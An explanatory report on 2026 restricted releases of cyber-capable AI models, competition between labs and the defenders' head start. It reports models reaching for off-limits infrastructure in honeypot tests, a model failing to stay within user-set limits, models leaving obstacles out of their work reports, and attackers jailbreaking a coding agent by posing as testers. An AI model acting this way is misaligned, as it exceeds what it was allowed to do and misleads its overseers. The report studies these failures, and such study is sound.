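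OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Neither reply rules out what the employees feared, since a company can have strict requirements and still decide that a model meets them.

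Mills describes a proposal to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse by outside customers, but the companies could still use the models to build stronger ones. The race might continue just as fast, while customers and independent researchers saw less of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and includes a section on reviewing models before internal use, so the public does get some information about them.

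Mills's article is good evidence of serious disagreement, but it cannot show how common each view is. With two dozen sources, Mills is unlikely to have reported the view of only one or two unhappy people. But the two companies employ thousands, worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist, and some of the sources were outside the companies.

The employees' main fear also concerned profit, which is not quite the same as competition. A company with no rivals would still be tempted to release a model, because withholding it would lose sales. Competition adds the risk that customers will leave for good and makes a delay harder to justify to investors.

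### How could anyone tell that a rival was the cause?

A short test before a launch is weak evidence that competition caused the hurry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, but no company trains, tests and documents a frontier model in eight days. Anthropic's launch could at most have led OpenAI to release its model slightly earlier, and OpenAI might equally have planned the date months before. To know whether OpenAI dropped any tests, someone would have to compare its original schedule with the final one.

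Other pressures can also make a company careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a race for market share among AI developers, in which investment in new abilities outruns investment in safety. It also lists problems that would remain without a race. A company may be too small to pay for the damage it could cause, so it has little to lose from the worst accidents. Founders may be overconfident, and managers may care too much about short-term profits. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues for mandatory insurance and so has an interest in finding such problems, but each is a plausible alternative explanation for a rushed launch.

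Experts think competition is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that lead to unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. They thought five risks would stay above 10% if companies and governments took practical precautions, but competition was not one of them.

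The experts saw each other's reasoning between rounds and could change their answers, which helps remove misunderstandings. But Saeri and colleagues stress that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The experts may have relied on the same press reports and formal models as everyone else, so their agreement adds little evidence about what happened inside a particular company.

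Company documents from the time, such as emails or meeting records, would be more convincing evidence than people's later recollections. The closest thing so far is Anthropic's policy, in which the company says it changed its commitments partly because of what rivals might do. This shows why a rule changed, but not that Anthropic would have paused under the old rule or that it has since released a model it would once have held back. For testing, the closest is the Journal's account of GPT-4o, in which sources linked the short schedule to Google's conference.

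OpenAI should already have some of the relevant records. Its framework requires it to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The records might show that the group asked for another month of testing and leadership refused because a rival was about to launch, which would leave little doubt that competition had cut testing short. They might instead show that leadership granted the month and accepted the competitive loss.

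## What happened when companies restricted releases in 2026?

OpenAI keeps such records private, but its release decisions and those of its rivals are public. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to sell its strongest model to the public. In November, OpenAI sold ordinary ChatGPT subscribers a model it had rated Critical, and relied on refusals and filters to stop the model from helping attackers. Over those seven months, companies moved from limiting who could use a model to limiting what each customer could do with it. Competition probably encouraged the change, but safeguards also improved, and the two effects are hard to separate.

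### Project Glasswing and GPT-5.5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it offered the model only to the companies and open-source developers in Project Glasswing. One reason was that users needed little skill to find and exploit software flaws with it. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked the model to look overnight for a flaw that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and who had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

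Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming the maintainers. Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details, so a flaw it reported on the day of the announcement could have stayed secret until 20 August.

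Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input and check for crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues still think attackers could gain first if AI companies release models carelessly. In arguing for Glasswing, they also assumed that others would soon have similar models. Without rivals, Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview in-house until maintainers had caught up. Competition therefore encouraged the restricted release, a compromise between keeping the model secret and selling it openly.

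The restriction was also fairly cheap for Anthropic, because a week later it had a new model, Opus 4.7, to sell to everyone else.

On 14 April, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security workers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counts it as the first of four cyber models between then and early November. OpenAI had already started a trusted-access programme in February, so Anthropic's Glasswing announcement did not give it the idea, though it might have brought the launch forward by days or weeks.

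On 23 April, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale, with a separate cyber version for vetted users. On the tests available at the time, GPT-5.5 was about as good at attacking software as the model Anthropic had withheld 16 days earlier. The two decisions were less contradictory than those results suggest, because Anthropic's partners had a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one used in some of the tests. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards on a model rated High, but not for restricting it to a few customers. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February.

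There is no sign that OpenAI dropped a restriction it had planned for GPT-5.5. But after OpenAI released the model, Anthropic stood to lose more business by restricting Mythos Preview, because customers who could not get it could now buy something close to it from OpenAI.

### Fable 5 and the 18-day suspension

In June, Anthropic started selling its next model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while only selected users could get Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its later models.

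Anthropic might have widened access because GPT-5.5 was attracting the customers it had turned away, or because it had needed the two months to build filters it trusted. The dates fit both explanations. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5 restricted slightly favours the second, since a company giving in to competition would have had less reason to restrict any model. But Anthropic could compete for ordinary coding, the most profitable part of the market, with Fable 5 alone.

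Customers then lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days, in an episode involving the US Commerce Department's export controls, which limit the sensitive technology American companies may supply to foreigners. The suspension is a poor example of a company choosing caution, because the department's rules may have required it. If Anthropic instead chose to stop sales because it was unsure what the rules allowed, its motive was legal risk rather than the model's danger. Competition would not have caused the restriction in either case, and Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to end it quickly, since 18 days is more than a third of a typical seven-week lead.

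### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. Three days later it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model for security testing. The Next Web argues that the two decisions were consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber was based on an older model that OpenAI rated High, and only vetted members of Daybreak could use it. OpenAI meant to sell Astra to the public, and that model might be Critical, one level above High.

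To guard against criminals using Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests and set a stricter limit for accounts it considered risky. It added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task, in case Astra attacked something by itself. OpenAI says it also began encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, to protect them from theft.

In one evaluation that drew on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks alongside tempting security infrastructure that the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, targeted that infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

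Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to Daybreak members first, with other customers to follow. OpenAI also initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue later.

Competition may have hurried OpenAI's release. Constellation Research writes that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals and of open-weight releases, and was trying to recover from the embarrassment of Hugging Face, both of which are reasons to want a big launch soon. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, says OpenAI is releasing the model "anyway" because of the years of research behind it. That would explain why OpenAI wanted the release, but it wouldn't show that the model was safe.

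OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for defenders. With unlimited time, it could have waited until its filters were more precise, but it released the model with crude ones that block too much. If OpenAI was rushing, the result was an overly strict restriction that hurt customers more than potential victims. That holds only if the filters also catch most of what they should, and about one in twelve of OpenAI's own jailbreaks still worked.

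### September: GPT-6.1 Astra, Google and Meta

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set.

This is the year's clearest case of a company giving up a planned release. The timing was also bad for OpenAI, because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later. OpenAI still did not release the model, which shows that competition does not always determine what a company releases.

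OpenAI gave up an upgrade to its flagship, but GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. OpenAI also appears to have released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) compares its price with that of the later GPT-6.2 Sol, and 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese report, dates the previous Sol to OpenAI's developer conference in September.

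OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve this model, because an agent that ignores its limits can hurt paying customers. The company largely lacks that reason when a model would harm only people who aren't its customers.

Riley reports that Google also limited its launch of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, giving vetted defenders access first. In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, though he also suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A week after Google's launch, Anthropic folded Project Glasswing, which had run separately for six months, into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access.

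By early October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all given vetted defenders access that ordinary customers lacked. Companies seem to copy this kind of restriction from each other, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" would predict. It is also easy to copy, because giving defenders the best model first wins a company grateful customers in banks and security firms. Stopping training brings no such benefit. No other company copied OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model, although none may have had a model that failed in the same way.

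### How Daybreak works

OpenAI's scheme is the most complicated of these. Suppose a bank's security tester finds a possible flaw in the bank's login page and asks for an exploit to prove it. With an ordinary account, a separate filter may block the request. If it doesn't, the model itself may refuse.

Daybreak Blue removes the first barrier. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, but that the model still refused some requests that would be equally useful to an attacker, such as testing live systems for ways in. Blue membership made almost no difference to advanced requests in OpenAI's testing because the model itself was doing most of the refusing.

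Daybreak Red also removes much of the second barrier by giving testers a different model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse less. In exchange, OpenAI checks members more closely and monitors what they do. By default, programs can call GPT-6 Cyber only from a network that OpenAI has approved, so a criminal who steals a tester's password needs more than the password to call the model from a program.

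Daybreak is also a sales channel. On its Daybreak page, OpenAI invites security companies to become partners and build its cyber models into the products they sell. A vetted worker might therefore use the models without ever dealing with OpenAI directly.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the widening circle

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. At first, only a select group within Daybreak Red could use the new model, and OpenAI promised it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer and gave individual researchers and more organisations early access to Astra through Blue.

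OpenAI tends to loosen its restrictions step by step. The newest model goes to a few people, the previous one to the whole tier, and older ones to wider groups. GPT-5.6-Cyber reached all of Daybreak Red 12 weeks after its launch. GPT-6 Cyber is more dangerous, but it was available to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by 1 December, less than four weeks after its launch. The two periods are not exactly comparable, because "eligible" may still exclude many Red members. But if the steps are getting shorter, competition could be one cause.

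There is a good safety argument for moving faster with the newer model, though. In the honeypot test, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something outside its permitted scope in 5.51% of runs when it had no special safety instructions. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, so OpenAI had less reason to fear that the model would cause trouble by itself. The improvement does not stop a dishonest member from misusing the model, and a more capable model is more useful to such a member.

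Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra broadly comparable, except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. If Irregular is right, Red members were waiting mainly for a version of Astra that would not refuse their requests.

### Did GPT-6.2 put restricted abilities on open sale?

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, twelve days after the release of GPT-6 Cyber. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both were available from the first day to developers and to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers. OpenAI rated both models Critical.

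According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, OpenAI let only vetted teams use its most capable cyber model because of the risk, then put models with comparable abilities on open sale two weeks later. The article concluded that a bank now had to assume that anyone probing its customer portal had such models too.

PYMNTS is right about what the models can do without safeguards. AISI confirmed this by testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off.

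But ordinary customers who buy the stronger model cannot use all those abilities. OpenAI published *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of release. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it had tightened access to the more permissive versions of Astra and planned to reserve them for a small group in Daybreak Red. Infobae reports that OpenAI also made the default refusals stricter for risky requests. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that this blocks some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for cyber tasks that the rules permit.

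The weak point is jailbreaks, which both models at first resisted less well than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's later adjustments solved only part of the problem. A skilled attacker who finds a prompt that works gets more help from GPT-6.2 Astra than from any OpenAI model previously on general sale. PYMNTS's advice to banks is sensible because a bank should plan for the most skilled attackers. But PYMNTS is wrong that anyone probing a portal now has these abilities, since the great majority will get a refusal.

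Competition shaped the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI cut to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. 极客公园 describes the launch as a counterattack and cites the independent ranking by Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 points, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. The average task cost $4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, about 15% of the $26.54 it cost with Fable 5.2.

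It is less clear that competition hastened the release. Fable 5.2 came out only eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra, and some things about Astra do look hurried. 极客公园 quotes the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who said eight minutes after launch that it was basically unusable, and Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who found it very unstable and odd. The models resisted jailbreaks less well at first. They also more often left out obstacles when they reported on their work, and OpenAI released them while it was still investigating why.

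The dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) are good evidence that OpenAI did not rush the model out in response to Anthropic's Fable 5.2. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access on 26 October, two weeks before Fable 5.2 launched. It reported its first findings on 30 October, received on 6 November new versions meant for launch, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI was close to a release before Fable 5.2 appeared, although it may have known or guessed that Anthropic was about to launch something.

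The testing also led OpenAI to change the product. An early version without the outer filters rarely refused requests for help evading the checks meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, which was evidently long enough to find a serious biology problem and see it fixed. These dates don't show whether the cyber testers had as much time.

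Competition made GPT-6.2 cheaper and perhaps somewhat less polished, but OpenAI still tightened its cyber restrictions. This put little of its business at risk, because few of its customers buy the flagship model to write exploits. Defenders who do want that help cannot easily get it from Fable 5.2 either, since Anthropic also restricts cyber work. OpenAI would face much more pressure to loosen its restrictions if a competitor openly sold such help with an equally good model.

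### GPT-6.2 Cyber, announced before it was available

On 1 December, at an AWS conference, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Cyber was "coming soon" to Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells AI models. OpenAI promised that the model would perform better on cyber tasks and use tokens more efficiently.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), a Chinese report, describes GPT-6.2 Cyber as launched, with early access for eligible customers, but notes that OpenAI published no test results, price or date for wider access. Blanco's *GPT-6.2 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model was still missing from OpenAI's public catalogue on 3 December, while GPT-6 Cyber was listed there with a price. OpenAI has so far only advertised GPT-6.2 Cyber, so it is too early to count it as a restricted release.

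OpenAI also announced that it will pay for up to $25 million in AWS credits for companies in essential services. At $50,000 per company, that is enough for 500 companies. They can spend the credits on Daybreak models until the end of March 2027. AWS and OpenAI will also send engineers to work inside customers' systems. JPMorgan Chase already uses OpenAI's cyber models through Bedrock to attack its own defences and find weak points.

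OpenAI announced its next cyber model less than four weeks after the previous one, and before the new one was available to buy. That suggests it is competing for as many eligible security customers as it can get, even though access is restricted.

### Caution, publicity or a shortage of chips?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they restrict models because the models are dangerous. But sceptics suggest that a company might want publicity, lack the computing power to serve everyone, or hope to charge more for a scarce product.

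The argument that these warnings serve as publicity has some force, because a company that calls its product too powerful to sell is also advertising its power. Anthropic's staff called Mythos Preview a "watershed moment for security". On the day OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

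Independent tests have mostly supported these warnings, although a true warning can also be good publicity. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, because the public learned of it from a newspaper and the reason was a defect. OpenAI also admitted that GPT-6.2 is less useful for permitted security work than the model it replaced. That is harder to explain as marketing too, because a company looking for publicity would want its model to seem dangerous without making it less useful.

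A shortage of computing power is a plausible explanation for the limits on Mythos Preview. Large new models are expensive to run, and Anthropic restricted access to the whole model, not only to its cyber functions. If Anthropic had lacked chips in April, it would have had to limit the number of users anyway. A shortage may also have slowed the start of Astra's release, when OpenAI gave a few customers access before the rest.

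A chip shortage mostly fails to explain the restrictions on later releases. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a coding request takes about as much computing power on either one. A shortage would give the company no reason to sell one version to everyone and make people apply for the other. A company short of chips would limit how much customers could use or raise its prices, but OpenAI cut Astra's price by a fifth on the day it tightened the model's cyber refusals.

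Neither company seems to be charging a premium for scarce access yet. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use, and OpenAI is handing out credits. These sums are small for companies of this size (the $100 million was about a third of one per cent of Anthropic's annual run rate at the time), but they suggest that the companies want relationships with banks, hospitals and power companies more than they want high prices now. That is still a commercial motive, because a bank that relies on Daybreak will not leave quickly, and OpenAI can raise its prices later.

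Competition gives companies another motive to restrict releases, which sceptics tend to overlook. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, and selling only to a short list of vetted customers makes this much harder than open sale does. OpenAI strengthened its protections against such copying with GPT-6.2, according to Mowshowitz's quotations from the system card. A company might therefore restrict its best model partly to keep its lead, and the public would be safer as a side effect, at least until the rival found another way to catch up.

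Caution explains more of the details of these restrictions than any other motive, particularly the features that annoy paying customers. But it has worked best where it lost companies few sales. They held back exploit-writing, which few customers buy, while still selling the coding ability that nearly all of them want. The main exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, where the danger was partly to the customers themselves.

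### The decisions in order

The last column gives the order of events and does not mean that one company's decision caused the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access | Stated or reported reason | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | Give defenders a head start | OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week later |
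| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | General sale; cyber version for vetted users | Safeguards for a High model | Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable for everyone, later suspended for about 18 days; Mythos for selected users | Misuse; US export controls were involved in the suspension | Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | Equip defenders before attackers | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
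| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, delayed since 7 August | Daybreak members, then general sale; advanced cyber work for testers only | Critical rating | Anthropic released Opus 5.5; Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to defenders first |
| Mid-September | A Meta Muse model | Delayed | Safety and security concerns | Google limited its own launch two weeks later |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI | Did not reliably stay within its limits | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later |
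| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders first | Priority for defenders | Anthropic created three levels of cyber access on 6 October |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Critical rating | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | General sale with stricter cyber refusals | Critical rating | Too early to tell |
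| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Cyber | Announced; not in the public catalogue on 3 December | Stronger help for defenders | Too early to tell |

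## How much protection does a restricted release buy?

A restricted release gives defenders a head start, which lasts from the day they get a model until attackers get a comparable one. It protects people only if it is long enough to find a flaw, report it, write a fix and get users to install it. With Claude Mythos Preview, the head start was too short to finish most of that work. The companies that had the model published far more flaws than before, but attackers exploited about as many flaws in those companies' products as before.

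### Sixteen days for a job that takes months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April. If the two models are comparable, the head start was 16 days. AISI's tests suggest they are close. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took over AISI's simulated company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

Many partners had been using the model for "several weeks" before the announcement, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing. A partner that started on 1 March would have had 53 days.

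Repairs usually take longer than either. Mosk uses records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software companies and logs the dates. Before they had Mythos Preview, the companies in Project Glasswing typically took about 109 days to fix a flaw after hearing of it, and they fixed only 28% of reported flaws within 90 days. (This is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very slow repairs.) At that pace, a company that received a report on 7 April would have its fix ready around 25 July, 93 days after GPT-5.5 went on sale.

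Companies may fix flaws faster when their own staff find them. Each publicly recorded flaw gets an identifier, which the company often reserves before it publishes the details. After the partners got Mythos Preview, the median time between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22. But a company may reserve the identifier only when the fix is nearly ready, so the full repair could take much longer than 22 days, which is already more than 16.

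By 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found. Carlini and colleagues wrote that thousands of serious flaws were still going through the company's reporting process, and warned that they might eventually have to relax its human checks.

A fix also has to reach users, and publishing it helps attackers in the meantime. An attacker can often find the flaw by comparing the old version of a program with the new one. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working exploits. The groups that package Linux for users take a median of one day after publication to provide a fix. Mosk has no data on when users install the fixes, but cites research showing that many organisations are slow to do so.

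### Safeguards on the rival's model

The head start is 16 days only if GPT-5.5 was as useful to a criminal as Mythos Preview would have been, but OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards. A criminal who can't get past them has to wait for a comparable model without safeguards, so the head start against that criminal lasts much longer.

Skilled attackers can sometimes get past safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got past the safeguards on Anthropic's coding agent by claiming to be testing defences, then used the agent for an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Against a group like that, safeguards on GPT-5.5 may not have added much to the 16 days. Safeguards matter more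 against amateurs, who also have the most to gain from a model because they can't do the work by hand.

GPT-5.5 was also weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, the skill attackers need most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested both models with their outer filters switched off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, although GPT-5.5 did slightly better on capture-the-flag exercises. The head start in building exploits was therefore probably longer than 16 days, even against attackers who could get round OpenAI's safeguards.

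### Open-weight models set the outer limit

The head start ends once an open-weight model can do the same work, even against attackers who can't get past OpenAI's safeguards, because anyone with enough computing power can run the open model with its refusals removed.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

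AISI has less confidence in the network result because it has few cyber ranges. It also did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so the real lag may be a little shorter. More importantly, both Chinese models matched closed models that predate Mythos Preview, and AISI says its estimate does not predict how soon an open-weight model will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

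CAISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It found the model about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and well below the best closed models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also found that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

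A weaker model's lower price may make up for some of its weakness. At the companies' listed prices, a long attempt on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

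Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the closed frontier. The gap was clearest in finished exploits. On 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 on average. But Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before April. On average it reached step 17 of 32. Opus 4.6 had reached step 16, which suggests a lag of about five months on this test, though the two institutes did not estimate a lag themselves. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the parameters.

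A month later, Z.ai claimed to have nearly caught up. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly above Mythos Preview's earlier 83.1%. Z.ai ran the tests itself and had trained GLM-5.3 specifically for such work, so the score may overstate the model's general ability. The company gave selected security partners access but held back the parameters for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released them under a licence that allows almost any use.

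The table compares these dates with a typical repair.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI sells GPT-5.5, with safeguards | 16 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, weaker at attacks than Mythos Preview | 100 |
| 25 July | Typical fix for a flaw reported on 7 April | 109 |
| 20 August | Anthropic's last date for publishing details of that flaw | 135 |
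| About 28 August | Z.ai's planned date for releasing GLM-5.3's parameters | 143 |

If GLM-5.3 is as good as Z.ai claims, a company that heard of a flaw on 7 April typically had about a month to distribute the fix before anyone could download a comparable model. If Anthropic's checks had delayed the report until 15 June, the company would typically have finished the fix on 2 October, about five weeks too late. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, less than the 16 days that Glasswing partners had before GPT-5.5, so few companies could have repaired much in that time.

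The same calculation gives a rough date for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models still trail by four to seven months, one will match it between January and April 2027. By then, anyone may be able to run a model that can take over AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy. Z.ai's results suggest the earlier end of that range, but Kimi K3 did not finish a single browser exploit, which suggests the later end or beyond. Organisations should prepare before it is clear which is right. Help Net Security reports that Britain's NCSC has warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

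### What the Glasswing companies did with the time

Mosk's November 2026 study is the best public evidence on what early access achieved. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected 177,104 software flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. He compares 13 organisations in Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese companies. The Chinese companies could not join because Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025.

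The method compares the change in the number of flaws published by the Glasswing organisations with the change at the Chinese companies over the same months, so a doubling in both groups would count as no effect. The number at the Glasswing organisations grew by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or roughly 36 more flaws per organisation per month. Serious flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their previous level. The increase also included flaws that no automatic check can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so Claude models seem to be useful beyond the memory flaws they are best known for.

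More of the discoveries came from the companies' own staff, who published about four flaws a month per organisation before April and 32 afterwards, so the increase probably didn't come just from better handling of outsiders' reports. It doesn't seem to come from clearing an old backlog either, because the time between reserving an identifier and publishing a flaw got shorter.

The 120% increase depends heavily on the comparison group. The Chinese companies used for comparison are mostly smaller, and their government restricts what they and local researchers can publish. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its rules in April and found none, but he can't rule out that the authorities held flaws back from every public database. When he instead compares the Glasswing organisations with 26 large companies outside China, the increase is only about 40% and less certain.

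That lower figure may understate the effect of having the model, because the comparison covers only April and May, before most of the growth. Some of the 26 may also have had access, since Anthropic had given it to more than 40 other organisations it did not name. The higher figure may overstate the effect, because the partners also got free use and a strong incentive to search.

The monthly averages in Mosk's data show how much individual organisations varied.

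| Organisation | Access at launch | Before April | April–May | June–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | Yes | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Yes | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a named partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| TP-Link | Barred | 7 | 10 | 18 |

The effect is hard to isolate after May, as Oracle's case shows. Oracle may have gained access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic added about 150 unnamed organisations in June, or it may have used another company's model. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for more than a month by then. If Oracle did this without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restriction gave its partners less of an advantage than the comparison with China suggests.

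### Could the maintainers keep up?

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. Companies dealt with the Zero Day Initiative's reports at least as quickly as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux packagers also kept up.

However, these measures cover only flaws that someone has fixed or published. A bottleneck would show up first in reports still waiting for a fix, which don't appear in the Zero Day Initiative's published records. Mosk cites a May update in which Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Most were not yet public. From June to September, the organisations in his sample together published about 1,900 flaws a month, counting minor ones. At that rate they would need more than five months to publish 10,000, even if they found nothing new. Some of the 10,000 were presumably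 in volunteer-maintained open-source software, whose maintainers may be much further behind.

Early results on individual projects are similarly mixed. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, FFmpeg's maintainers had fixed three of the flaws the model found, while many others were still being reported. Finding more flaws is useful only if someone has time to fix them, and a longer head start would not provide more maintainers. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, but it promised partners and others up to $100 million in model use, which pays for more searching.

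### Did attackers lose anything?

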